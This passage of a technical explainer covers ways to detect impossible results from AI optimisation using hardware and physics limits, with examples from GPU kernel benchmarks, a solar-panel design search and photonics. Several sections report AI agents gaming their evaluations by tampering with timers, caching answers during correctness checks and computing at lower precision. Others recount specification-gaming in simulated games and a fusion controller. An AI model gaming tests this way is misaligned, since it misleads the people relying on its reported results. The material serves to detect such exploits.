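Whether that is plausible depends on the number format. Sakana AI also lists a kernel for an ordinary product of a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix and a 4,096 × 2,048 matrix. It takes 0.43 milliseconds and has a speed-up of 1.00, so PyTorch took the same time. That is about 40 trillion operations per second, or 4% of the H100's BF16 peak. A reviewer who used the BF16 peak would conclude that the speed-up of 147 might just be possible. But KernelBench specifies its tasks in FP32, as Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. The H100's peak for ordinary FP32 arithmetic is only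 about 67 trillion operations per second, so PyTorch was running at 60% of it. From that baseline, skipping the zeros can give a speed-up of at most 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10.

A kernel can get around this limit by doing the arithmetic in a shorter number format, if the result is still accurate enough to pass the test. But the inputs and the result stay in FP32, so the kernel still has to move 4 bytes per number. Calculating how long that takes requires the size of the matrices, which Sakana AI's announcement does not give. In the diagonal task, PyTorch took about 2.7 milliseconds to compute the full product of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. If the matrices here were the same size, a kernel 147 times as fast would have to finish in about 0.018 milliseconds.

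| What the kernel does | Minimum time | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the zeros, FP32 arithmetic | 0.34 ms | 8 |
| Skips the zeros, BF16 arithmetic | 0.040 ms | 67 |
| The same, without writing the zeros in the result | 0.030 ms | 90 |

Memory sets the limit in the last two rows. None of the three comes near 147, so the claim is impossible under these assumptions. It could still be true if the reference code did something much slower than one matrix product. The limit would also change if the matrices were small enough to stay in the GPU's cache, its fast on-chip memory, between timing runs. A reviewer should ask for the size, the format and the baseline time in milliseconds before rejecting the claim.

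### Fake speed-ups in the benchmark itself

Sakana AI's researchers published a second paper later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It describes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with "fake speedups of 50-120x" and attributes them to flaws in the tasks, which an AI system can exploit without tampering with the evaluator.

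One of the two examples has a speed-up of 124. The task ends with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list contains only one number, so its share is always 1 and the final result is the same for every input. The AI-written kernel used that constant. The limit for the full computation doesn't apply to a kernel like this, because producing a constant takes almost no arithmetic.

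The other example is a kernel for the diagonal task, with a 51-fold speed-up. It computes the right answer from its inputs, and its speed is below the hardware limit. Lange and colleagues count the speed-up as fake because the PyTorch baseline was needlessly slow. They also list the triangular tasks as having inefficient baselines, which would explain a sixfold gain but not a 147-fold one.

The improved system's average speed-up on 200 KernelBench tasks was 3.13x, but this fell to 1.49x without the nearly 90 flawed tasks. The researchers' replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel on several input sizes and starting conditions, so memorising one answer no longer works. The best speed-ups there were about 2.5x, and some kernels lost their speed advantage on input sizes that the search had not used.

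### Calculating limits automatically

Working out a limit by hand is easy for one matrix product but tedious for hundreds of tasks. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a tool called SOLAR, which calculates the speed-of-light time for each task in its benchmark. The benchmark, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models and runs on NVIDIA's B200 GPU.

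SOLAR runs the PyTorch code once and records every operation and the sizes of its inputs and outputs. It then rewrites each operation as a formula with indices. A matrix product, for example, becomes Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ AᵢₖBₖⱼ, and multiplying the ranges of i, j and k gives the number of multiplications. If SOLAR has no rule for an operation, a language model writes one, and SOLAR tests it by comparing its output with PyTorch's. Finally, SOLAR adds up the operations and bytes and divides them by the GPU's peak rates.

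The byte count leaves out intermediate results that can stay on the chip. For example, one task multiplies two matrices and adds a third to the product. PyTorch does this in two steps and stores the product in main memory in between, but a single kernel can do both steps without storing the product there. That kernel has to move only 126 million bytes, which takes the B200 about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so it sets the minimum run time.

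The peak rates must match the test conditions. Arithmetic speed is proportional to the GPU's clock speed, so Lin and colleagues lock the clock at 1,500 MHz and calculate the limits for that speed. If the GPU ran at 1,800 MHz instead, a legitimate kernel could finish in 17% less time than the calculated minimum.

### The SOL score

SOL-ExecBench rates each kernel by how close it comes to the limit. The SOL score (for "speed of light") is

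S = (T_b − T_SOL) ÷ ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

where T_k is the kernel's time, T_b the baseline's time and T_SOL the speed-of-light time. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A kernel that gives wrong answers scores 0. With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, the scores are:

| Kernel's time (microseconds) | Speed-up | SOL score |
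|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 1.25 (impossible) |

Saving 25 microseconds raises the score by 0.17 when the kernel starts at 100 microseconds and by 0.33 when it starts at 75. The larger increase makes some sense, because the last savings are usually the hardest.

Lin and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 235 tasks. Its median score was 0.732 with the PyTorch code as the baseline, which means it typically closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit.

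The speed-ups of these kernels were only weakly correlated with how close they were to the limit (0.10 on logarithmic scales). Within a single task, doubling a kernel's speed halves the ratio of its running time to the minimum the hardware allows. But PyTorch's code is close to the limit on some tasks and far from it on others. A kernel can be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the hardware needs, while on another task a kernel 1.3 times as fast as PyTorch might already be at the limit.

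One result in the paper fails this kind of check. Lin and colleagues define the "headroom reclaimed" as the time a kernel saves divided by the most it could save. They report shares from below 0.2 to above 0.8 for kernels with a speed-up of 3. But a kernel that runs three times as fast as the baseline saves two-thirds of the baseline's total time, so its share can't be lower than two-thirds. Unless the plotted values combine several input sizes, the lower value must be wrong.

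### When a kernel beats the limit

If a measured time is below the speed-of-light time that SOLAR calculates, Lin and colleagues check both the submission for exploits and SOLAR's calculation for mistakes. SOLAR can set the limit too high because it uses only the sizes of the inputs, not their values. For two triangular matrices, it would count the operations of a full product, six times as many as necessary. A legitimate kernel that skipped the zeros could then run faster than the calculated limit allows.

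Most exploits are detected by methods other than hardware limits. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of the agent's submissions, or 14.5%, after automatic checks during the test and a language model's review of the code. The most common exploit, found in 259 submissions, was calculating in a less precise format than the task required. Another 134 tampered with the timing functions, and 100 did some of the work where the timer did not register it. In 67 cases, the kernel stored the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs.

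The evaluator now changes the inputs between runs, clears the cache and checks that the timer is unaltered. Since new exploits still turn up, a person reviews every kernel before it becomes a baseline. Stanford's KernelBench maintainers also recommend inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand, because the models kept finding new exploits after each fix.

### Steering an agent with the limit

An AI agent that knows the limit can also use it to decide what to try next. Hari and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, tested this on 59 KernelBench tasks with an H100 and three OpenAI models that were current when the experiments began in December 2025: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Each agent had 40 attempts per task. In some set-ups it could write kernels in a compact, purpose-built language, so it didn't have to write most of the low-level code.

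The guided agent starts by dividing its best time so far by the speed-of-light time. It then lists ideas for improvement and ranks them with a formula that uses each idea's expected speed-up and risk. When the best kernel takes more than five times the speed-of-light time, the formula gives extra weight to ideas with larger expected speed-ups. For example, suppose two ideas are equally risky, but one is expected to make the kernel 4 times as fast and the other 1.5 times. At five times the speed-of-light time, the first idea scores 2.7 times as high as the second. At 50 times, the formula squares the expected speed-ups, so the first idea scores 7.1 times as high.

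When the agents used the compact language, guidance helped the two weaker models but not GPT-5.2. It raised the average speed-up over PyTorch from 1.27 to 1.56 for GPT-5-mini and from 1.69 to 2.07 for GPT-5, while GPT-5.2 went from 2.85 to 2.79. These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large values. The evidence for GPT-5-mini is not very strong, because a repeat with a stricter prompt reached only 1.22, although the guided agent again did better than the unguided one. Guidance also included planning steps and notes on earlier attempts, so the gains can't be attributed to the hardware limit alone.

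Knowing the limit also helps in deciding when an agent should stop working on a task. Hari and colleagues replayed their logs to see what would have happened if the agent had stopped once its kernel was close to the limit or no longer improving. The best stopping rules would have saved 19–43% of the tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, while keeping at least 95% of the average speed-up. These savings are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best rule for each set-up after seeing the results.

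### Filtering results with the limit

Hari and colleagues also used the limit to look for exploits. They flagged any kernel whose runtime was more than 10% below the speed-of-light time, a margin that allowed for measurement noise. They used the FP16 limit here because agents were allowed to calculate in FP16, a 2-byte format that the H100 processes much faster than FP32. With an FP32 limit, they would have flagged legitimate kernels.

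This test flagged few kernels, because most exploits were not fast enough to beat the limit. A language model that reviewed the code found many more. It also received the limit calculation, which lists the operations a kernel should perform and so makes missing work easier to spot. A third check removed attempts that only called PyTorch's existing functions. Those attempts gave correct answers, but the experiment was about writing new kernels.

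Together, the checks removed between 7 and 314 attempts per set-up, out of about 2,360. Without the code review, GPT-5.2's average speed-up in one set-up would have been 5.34 instead of 2.85. Stronger models exploited the tests more often, and agents that found an exploit tended to reuse it in later attempts. Telling GPT-5-mini not to cheat did not reliably help, and in one set-up the number of attempts flagged as exploits rose from 50 to 95.

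The same filter leaves more modest speed-ups in Sakana AI's archive. Hari and colleagues looked for the fastest kernel that passed a code review for each of the 59 tasks, and accepted one for 52 of them. These kernels had an average speed-up of 1.13x by Sakana AI's own timings.

Across the 59 tasks, the FP16 limit allows an average speed-up of 7.46 over PyTorch. The best legitimate kernels from all of Hari and colleagues' runs combined reached 3.91. A reviewer could immediately reject a reported average of 10 on the same tasks, hardware and baseline. But GPT-5.2's inflated average of 5.34 is below the limit, so it took a review of the code to show that it was false.

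## How do search systems find designs that break physics inside a simulator?

Unlike GPU programs, which are timed on real machines, solar structures and optical devices are usually evaluated in simulations that approximate the physics. A search can exploit these approximations, just as coding agents exploited the timing code.

### Why a search finds the errors

A search keeps the designs that score highest. Suppose a simulator is right about 9,990 of 10,000 candidate designs, and the best of those is 2.3 times as good as the baseline. If a bug makes the other ten appear 3 or 4 times as good as the baseline, the search will report one of those ten. An evolutionary search also builds new candidates from the winners, so later candidates exploit the bug more effectively.

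Small random errors also produce a false gain when a search picks the design with the best score. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good and the simulator's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations, so the winner looks about 16% better than it is. With only ten designs, it would look about 8% better.

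A more capable search can also find exploits that weaker ones missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems surprising their developers. In one, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack was supposed to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a mold that causes hallucinations, which make every monster look like a randomly chosen creature. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the scoring program counted that as success. The agent was scored as succeeding 40% of the time, on a task where earlier methods often failed. Earlier agents had not found this trick, perhaps because they explored less.

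Developers of design systems routinely run into such problems. *NeutronGym* (2026), in which language models design neutron instruments, lists nine failures in its own reward and task generator. Calibration and trial runs exposed five, and the other four led to changes in the environment's design. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, also suffered from reward hacking until its developers changed the metric.

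### The search for a better solar structure

A flat solar panel on a roof wastes much of the morning and evening sun, which strikes it at a shallow angle. *Solar Energy Generation in Three Dimensions* (Bernardi, Ferralis and Grossman, 2011) reports measurements of upright structures built from solar cells and mirrors. They produced 2 to 20 times as much energy per unit of roof area as a fixed flat panel, but needed 1.5 to 4 times as much cell area for each unit of energy.

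In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Google researchers Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used AI to look for better shapes. They first gave the earlier paper to Antigravity, Google's coding agent, and asked it to reproduce the main results. Antigravity found the original simulation code online, got it running and spotted several small errors in it. For example, the code calculated how light bends at a second surface before updating the refractive index for that surface.

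The researchers then ran a search system called ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. The program produced a list of triangular panels inside a box, and the score was the energy the panels would collect in Boston on 21 June. The simulator calculated the sun's position every six minutes of simulated time. It divided each panel into small cells and traced a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun to check whether another panel blocked it. It then calculated how much light the cell absorbed and followed the reflected light for one bounce.

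### Floating panels and invisible slivers

The first searches found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel. The panels in these designs hung unsupported in mid-air, which let sunlight pass underneath and reach other panels. The simulator might have calculated the sunlight correctly, but it did not model gravity.

Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a test that starts from the panels touching the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. If the test cannot reach every panel, the design gets a heavy penalty.

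The next search produced stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The gaps between them were so small that rounding errors made the ray tracer miss the panel in front, so light appeared to pass through it. Several panels in a stack could then collect the same sunlight, and the simulator counted it each time. Some designs also had panels outside the box, where no shadows reached them.

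Brenner and colleagues responded by penalizing overlapping panels and strictly enforcing the box. For each exploit, they ran the search, had Antigravity and a human expert inspect the results, patched the simulator or the score, and searched again.

### The designs that survived

With the patches in place, the researchers ran separate searches with different limits on the total panel area. For comparison, they used the earlier work's human-designed "open cube," which has four walls and a floor but no lid.

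| Design | Panel area (multiples of the base) | Daily energy (mWh) | Compared with flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| Tilted Sawtooth | up to 3 | 1,837.8 | 1.82 |
| High Table | up to 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (human design) | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity | up to 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle | up to 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

The High Table has a flat roof and two walls that face east and west. It has 40% less panel area than the open cube but collects 89% as much energy. The best design overall is a cavity open to the south, with a dividing wall down the middle that catches the low morning and evening sun. It collects 2.9% more energy than an open cube of equal panel area.

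The Tilted Waffle was allowed four times as much area as the cavity but collected slightly less. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to its closely packed walls shading each other, and suggest that the designs may be approaching a physical limit.

### A limit from the outline of the box

Engineers can calculate such a ceiling without a simulator. A structure cannot absorb more direct sunlight than falls on the box that contains it. The power available is the area of the box's outline, as seen from the sun, times the strength of the sunlight. The number and arrangement of panels inside do not change this limit.

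The estimate that follows is this reference's own calculation, not a result from the paper. Take a box with a square base of side L and height h, with its walls facing north, south, east and west. An arrow of length 1 that points at the sun has an upward, an east–west and a north–south component. Ignoring their signs, the outline has the area

outline = L² × up + L × h × (east–west + north–south)

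On 21 June the sun is 23.44° north of the equator. At 42.36° north, if H is the angle the sun has moved since solar noon (15° per hour), the components are

up = 0.268 + 0.678 cos H

east–west = 0.917 sin H

north–south = 0.618 cos H − 0.294

Brenner and colleagues give the strength of direct sunlight, in watts per square metre, as

I = 1,488 × 0.7^AM, where AM = (1 ÷ up)^0.678

Here AM allows for the greater thickness of air that sunlight crosses when the sun is low. For a cube with a base of one square metre, these formulas give:

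| Hours from solar noon | Sunlight (W/m²) | Outline of cube (m²) | Power reaching cube (W) | Power entering flat panel (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,027 | 1.27 | 1,305 | 835 |
| 2 | 1,001 | 1.56 | 1,557 | 734 |
| 4 | 902 | 1.42 | 1,278 | 458 |
| 6 | 623 | 1.48 | 921 | 115 |
| 7 | 248 | 1.43 | 356 | 9 |

The last column is smaller partly because the panel's cover reflects at least 14% of the light, and much more when the sun is low. The solar cells turn 12% of the absorbed light into electricity in every design, so the efficiency cancels out of the comparison.

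Adding up the whole day in half-hour steps gives 17.8 kilowatt-hours of sunlight reaching the cube and 6.88 entering the flat panel. No structure inside the cube can therefore collect more than 17.8 ÷ 6.88 ≈ 2.59 times as much as the flat panel. For other heights, the ceiling is

largest possible yield = 1.19 + 1.40 × h ÷ L

in multiples of the flat panel's yield. Turning the cube can make its outline wider, but even a cube that always presented its widest outline to the sun could not exceed 2.8.

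The paper's figures provide a check on this arithmetic. Its flat panel has a peak power of 122.7 milliwatts, so the day's energy equals 8.25 hours at peak power. The calculation gives 8.24 hours with reflection losses and 8.43 without them, which confirms that the baseline includes those losses.

### Which box did the search use?

The ceiling depends on the height of the box, and the paper gives two different heights. Its description of the model has a box 20 metres wide and 10 metres high, but its instructions to the language model allow a height of 20 metres. In the lower box the ceiling would be 1.89, and even the human-designed open cube would exceed it, at 2.24. The final comparison must therefore use a taller box, and a cube is the natural choice because the open cube fits exactly inside it.

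The simulated structures were apparently small models, as tall as they were wide. At 12% efficiency, a panel 20 metres square would produce about 330 kilowatt-hours on that day, but the paper reports about one watt-hour, which fits a panel 3.5 centimetres square. The Tilted Waffle's channels are also about 3.5 centimetres deep, since they are about 1.75 millimetres wide and 20 times as deep. Scaling the structures up or down does not affect the ratios.

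The simulated panels probably absorbed light on both sides, although the paper describes them as single-sided. If the open cube's walls absorbed light only on the outside, it would collect about 1.4 times as much as the flat panel. With walls that absorb on both sides, it could collect about 2.3 times as much, which is close to the reported 2.24. The ceiling holds for any kind of panel.

### What the outline limit rules out

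All the final designs stay within the theoretical maximum. The south-facing cavity collects 89% of it and the Tilted Waffle 88%. Extra panels barely mattered partly because the designs already absorb most of the light that reaches the box. A later search could beat the open cube by at most about 16% in the same box on the same day, so a reported 20% gain would be wrong.

If "about four times" in the first results refers to the daily energy collected inside the box, it is far above the ceiling. A fourfold yield is possible only if the box is at least twice as tall as it is wide. Floating panels alone cannot explain the result, because they can catch only light that enters the box. Something else must then have raised the score, such as panels outside the box or light counted more than once.

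Checking scores against the ceiling would have exposed this error on the first day, before anyone looked at the shapes. The patches would still have been necessary, because a floating design that scored 2.4 would have passed the check.

The limit also applies only to one date and place. In December the sun stays low in Boston, so a flat panel collects little light while the walls of a cube collect much more. The same calculation for the winter solstice gives a ceiling between six and seven times the flat panel's yield. Bernardi and colleagues measured factors of up to 20, which do not contradict the June ceiling because a tall structure can greatly outperform a flat panel when the sun is low.

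### The same pattern in games and laboratories

Many exploits in the collection by Dharna and colleagues resemble those of the solar search. Some involve the edge of the simulated world. In a hide-and-seek game, the hiders grabbed a wall to hide behind and kept running away with it until the researchers put a boundary around the playing area. The hiders then learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle to send them through the boundary, where the seekers could not use them. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over the hiders' fort, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground.

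The risk is greater if the simulator is a neural network trained to imitate a game or a physical process. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of the game Doom, where it had to avoid monsters' fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the fireballs from forming. This worked only in the imitation, because it led to situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the network's predictions were wrong.

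Testing on real hardware removes the simulator's errors but not the flaws in the score. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to wire up a real circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency of such a circuit. One result earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit had become a radio, with its wiring acting as an antenna that picked up signals from nearby computers. Those signals looked steady enough during the two milliseconds of the test. As with the solar box, checking such a circuit requires asking what comes in from outside.

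Sometimes the performance is real but a constraint is missing. An AI controller at a Swiss fusion laboratory kept the hot plasma in a reactor stable, to the physicists' surprise. But it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. After the physicists asked them not to do that again, the researchers took those coils away from the controller and retrained it successfully.

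An apparent exploit can also turn out to be a discovery. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn let a program search for optics experiments that entangle photons, or link their properties. He gave it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three possible linked states. He thought the best possible result was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a valid design with 10. Krenn had arrived at 9 by assuming that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, all the photons came from one crystal or the other, and which crystal it was became an additional linked property.

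### Limits for devices without a textbook formula

For many devices, nobody has published a formula for the best possible performance. A conservation law can often supply one, as it did for the solar structure. An engineer draws a boundary around the device, chooses a quantity that nothing inside can create, such as energy, and adds up how much enters. The total output of that quantity cannot exceed the total input.

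Suppose an AI system designs an optical splitter and reports that 60% of the light at one wavelength goes to each of two outputs. That adds up to 120%, which is impossible for a device with no power supply of its own. But a splitter that sends 90% of the red light to one output and 90% of the blue to another is possible, because the 100% limit applies to each colour separately.

Such limits can be far too generous because they ignore how waves behave inside the device. A tighter limit requires computation, but searching all possible devices for the best one is usually hopeless. A chip with 1,000 small cells, each either silicon or air, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible designs. In 2018, Angeris, Vučković and Boyd showed in *Computational Bounds For Photonic Design* how to calculate, without examining each design, a value that none of them can beat.

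Allowing some impossible devices as well as all the real ones makes the problem easier. If the best score in this larger collection is 12.5, where lower is better, no real device can score below 12.5. The larger collection must be simple enough for a computer to find its exact minimum, but not so large that the minimum is too low to be useful.

### A bound worked by hand

The method is easiest to follow for a device with only one cell. Let z be the strength of the light field in the cell and θ a property of its material, which the designer can set anywhere from 0 to 1. The physics of the cell is

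(1 + θ) × z = 1

The designer wants a field of 2, and the score is ½(z − 2)², so 0 would be perfect. Now add a second term to the score:

½(z − 2)² + ν × ((1 + θ)z − 1)

For any device that obeys the physics, the second bracket is zero, so the new score equals the old one for any value of ν. The new score is also defined for combinations of z and θ that break the physics, and these are the impossible devices that the method allows.

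When ν = 1, the new score for any given θ is lowest at z = 1 − θ, where it equals ½ + θ − ½θ². This minimum rises from 0.5 to 1 as θ goes from 0 to 1, so no real device can score below 0.5, and a reported score of 0.3 would be impossible.

In this case the bound is exact, because setting θ to 0 gives a field of 1 and a score of ½(1 − 2)² = 0.5. Other values of ν give correct but weaker bounds. With ν = 0.5, for example, the same steps show only that no device can score below 0.375. The computer therefore searches for the ν that gives the highest bound.

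For one cell this is unnecessary, because the field can only lie between 0.5 and 1 and the best choice is obvious. With thousands of cells, the best design is no longer obvious, because the field in each cell depends on the material in all the others. But once each cell has its own ν, the minimum over the materials splits into a small calculation for each cell. Finding the best set of ν values is then a convex problem, so a computer can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall.

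### How close the bounds come

Angeris and colleagues tested the method on a simulated resonator, a device that traps waves, divided into a grid of 251 × 251 cells. The resonator had to concentrate waves of three frequencies in three different places, and lower scores were better. An ordinary design program scored 5,145 and the bound was 4,733, so the design was at most 8.7% worse than the best possible one. If an AI system reported a score of 4,500, the result would be impossible, while 4,900 would be a legitimate improvement if it survived checking. Calculating the bound took under ten minutes, about as long as finding the design.

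Some later bounds were even tighter. In *Heuristic Methods and Performance Bounds for Photonic Design* (Angeris, Vučković and Boyd, 2020), the best design for a different device with the same number of cells scored 11.9, and the lower bound was 11.7, a difference of 1.7%. Computing the bound took 49 seconds on an old laptop, and finding the design took about six minutes. A second design program ran for 23 minutes and got down only to 190.7, and nobody could have told how poor that was without the bound or the better design.

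These bounds assume that the physics holds exactly. Design programs often stop when the equations balance to within a small tolerance, so a result slightly beyond the bound may only mean that the equations need to be solved more precisely. Device size is a bigger obstacle, because as of 2020 computers could not calculate such bounds in a reasonable time for many of the larger devices engineers had already built, including a three-colour splitter and a particle accelerator on a chip.

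A computed bound can also be loose. Amaolo, Chao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to communication in *Maximum Shannon Capacity of Photonic Structures*, asking how high the capacity could go with the best possible structure and a fixed power budget. Shannon's formula takes the signal-to-noise ratio as given, but a designer can raise that ratio by shaping the antennas and the material between them.

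One method for calculating a limit on capacity requires only some consequences of the equations of electromagnetism, such as the conservation of power on average, instead of requiring the equations to hold exactly at every point. Every real structure meets these weaker conditions, so none can exceed the maximum capacity calculated from them, whatever its shape.

In their examples, the bounds were within a factor of ten of what computer-designed structures achieved. If a bound is eight times the capacity of the best known design, a reviewer can reject a claimed tenfold gain immediately. A claimed threefold gain is below the bound, so the reviewer can't tell from the bound alone whether any real structure could achieve it.

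## When a result exceeds the limit, which of the two is wrong?

A result above a limit has four possible explanations. Someone misread or misconverted the claim, the measurement or simulation is faulty, someone computed the limit wrongly, or the limit is right but assumes something untrue of this design. Testing them in that order makes sense because the first test needs only the report, the second needs the program, and the last needs an understanding of how the design works.

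| Explanation | Quickest test | Typical excess |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or misconverted claim | Recompute it from raw bits, seconds, hertz and watts | A fixed factor such as 2, 8 or 1,000 |
| Faulty measurement or simulation | Remove something the design cannot work without | Any size, often growing as the search runs longer |
| Wrongly computed limit | Apply the limit to a design that everyone trusts | A few per cent from a rounded input, more from a wrong formula |
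| Assumption that does not hold | Switch off the feature that breaks it | The factor that the feature predicts |

### What each test looks for

A unit conversion error usually multiplies every result by the same factor, so if a design exceeds its limit by a factor of 2 at every setting, the units are the first thing to check.

For a simulation, the reviewer can remove a necessary input and check that the output falls to zero. A radio link should deliver no data when the transmitter is off, and a solar structure should produce nothing at midnight. The reviewer can also run the search for longer. A real design improves more slowly as it approaches a limit, but the limit doesn't constrain gains that come from a bug, so an excess that climbs from 20% to 60% to 300% suggests that the evaluator is wrong.

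A trusted design can expose a mistake in the limit. Suppose a reviewer forgets to convert an SNR of 30 dB to a plain ratio. Shannon's limit then comes out at 4.95 bits per symbol instead of 9.97, and the V.34 telephone modem, which carried about 9.8, would seem impossible.

An excess of a few per cent may come from timing noise, a rounded data-sheet figure or a GPU running slightly above its assumed clock speed, so the first step is to repeat the measurement with exact inputs. Lin and colleagues treat any runtime below their limit as a reason to review both the kernel and the limit.

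The fourth explanation is the easiest to abuse, since anyone can defend an impossible result by saying that the limit doesn't apply. But a design that breaks one of the limit's assumptions normally has to stay within a different limit.

### Several antennas

At an SNR of 18 dB, a power ratio of 63.1, Shannon's formula allows 6.0 bits per second per hertz for a link with one antenna at each end. A link with four antennas at each end can deliver several times as much. Each receive antenna picks up a different mixture of the four transmitted signals. If the mixtures differ enough, the receiver can separate the signals, as one solves four equations for four unknowns, and the link carries four streams in the same band.

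Engineers call this MIMO, for multiple-input, multiple-output. If t transmit antennas share the power equally, the capacity formula that Ekin derives becomes

C = log₂ det(I + (SNR ÷ t) × HHᴴ) = Σ log₂(1 + SNR × λᵢ ÷ t)

H is the matrix of signal strengths and phases between each transmit and receive antenna, and Hᴴ is its conjugate transpose. Each λᵢ is an eigenvalue of HHᴴ and is the power gain of one stream. SNR is the average signal-to-noise ratio at each receive antenna. If the 16 paths have an average power gain of 1, the four eigenvalues add up to 16 on average, and the capacity depends on how evenly that total is spread across them.

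| Link at 18 dB | Eigenvalues | Limit (bits/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| One antenna at each end | 1 | 6.0 |
| 4 × 4, perfectly separable streams | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 24.0 |
| 4 × 4, rich scattering | random | 19.7 on average |
| 4 × 4, one usable path | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 8.0 |
| The same, with all power aimed into that path | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 10.0 |

In rich scattering, signals bounce off many objects, so the 16 paths vary randomly and independently. The average of 19.7 comes from an integral by Emre Telatar, which *Dispersion Analysis of Infinite Constellations in Ergodic Fading Channels* (2013) reproduces. It assumes that the receiver knows the channel and, as *Ergodic MIMO Mutual Information* (2019) explains, that each coded block lasts long enough to pass through many channel states.

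Antennas that stand close together with a clear view of a distant receiver produce nearly identical mixtures, so only one stream gets through. Barton (2016), in *MIMO Architectures for Efficient Communication in Space*, studies links between spacecraft, where nothing scatters the signal. The number of usable streams is then at most about

(area ÷ (wavelength × distance))²

where the area is the region over which the antennas are spread at each end. With a wavelength of 1 centimetre and a distance of 1 kilometre, four streams need antennas spread over about 20 square metres, a circle 5 metres across.

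Barton also holds the total transmit power and the total antenna area fixed, because both add to the cost of a launch. Splitting one antenna into four leaves each with a quarter of the area. If the original link had an SNR of 18 dB, the best 4 × 4 replacement reaches 9.2 bits per second per hertz, and a 4 × 4 replacement with a single usable path reaches only 4.1. When an AI system reports a fourfold gain from four antennas, part of that gain may therefore come from using four times the total antenna area.

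### Multiplying matrices with fewer operations

The usual method of multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ operations, and the speed-of-light times given earlier for matrix products use that count. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs fewer. He cut each matrix into four blocks and replaced the usual eight block products with seven. The upper right block of the result, for example, is normally A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. Strassen computed it as

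A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂

The two A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel. This still takes two products, but each is also used in another block of the result, so the whole calculation needs fewer products. The extra additions matter little for large blocks.

One level of Strassen's method removes an eighth of the multiplications, so a kernel can beat a limit based on 2N³ by a factor of up to 8 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.14. Applying the method again inside each block leaves 49 of the original 64 block multiplications, for a factor of up to 1.31. For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100, the arithmetic limit falls from 0.138 milliseconds to 0.121 with one level and 0.106 with two.

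Real kernels achieve part of this. In *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs*, Huang, Yu and van de Geijn (2018) measured speed-ups over NVIDIA's own library of up to 1.11 with one level and 1.19 with two. In *FalconGEMM*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that picks a suitable fast method for each matrix size. It was on average 7.5% to 17.9% faster than the best ordinary library across six combinations of processor and number format.

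Many of the FalconGEMM results exceed the hardware's peak arithmetic rate because the metric divides the ordinary method's operation count by the running time, although the kernel performs fewer operations. This metric makes comparisons with ordinary kernels fair. Zhu and colleagues explain it openly, and without that explanation the results would look like an exploit.

The gain disappears when matrices are too small, because a Strassen kernel has to store and reload the sums of blocks. Zhu and colleagues' formula for the break-even size assumes that these memory transfers do not overlap with the arithmetic. For square BF16 matrices and one level of Strassen's method, it gives about 1,900 rows on their H20 GPU but about 15,000 on an H100, whose arithmetic is much faster relative to its memory. Since 4,096 rows is well below the H100 figure, a report of 0.121 milliseconds for that product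 on an H100 deserves a close look, though it is possible in principle.

*Fast matrix multiplication* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.8 over the GPU alone, using one or two levels of a fast method. Two levels of Strassen account for a factor of at most 1.31. The rest is possible because the CPU shared the work, so a limit for the GPU alone doesn't apply.

*Emulation of Complex Matrix Multiplication based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* (2025) reports speed-ups of about 3.6 to 6.5 times for single-precision complex matrices on two recent NVIDIA chips. The method computes remainders modulo several small numbers and reconstructs the full result from them. Fast low-precision units can do this work, so the relevant limit is their peak rate, not the single-precision units' peak rate.

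### What AlphaEvolve changed

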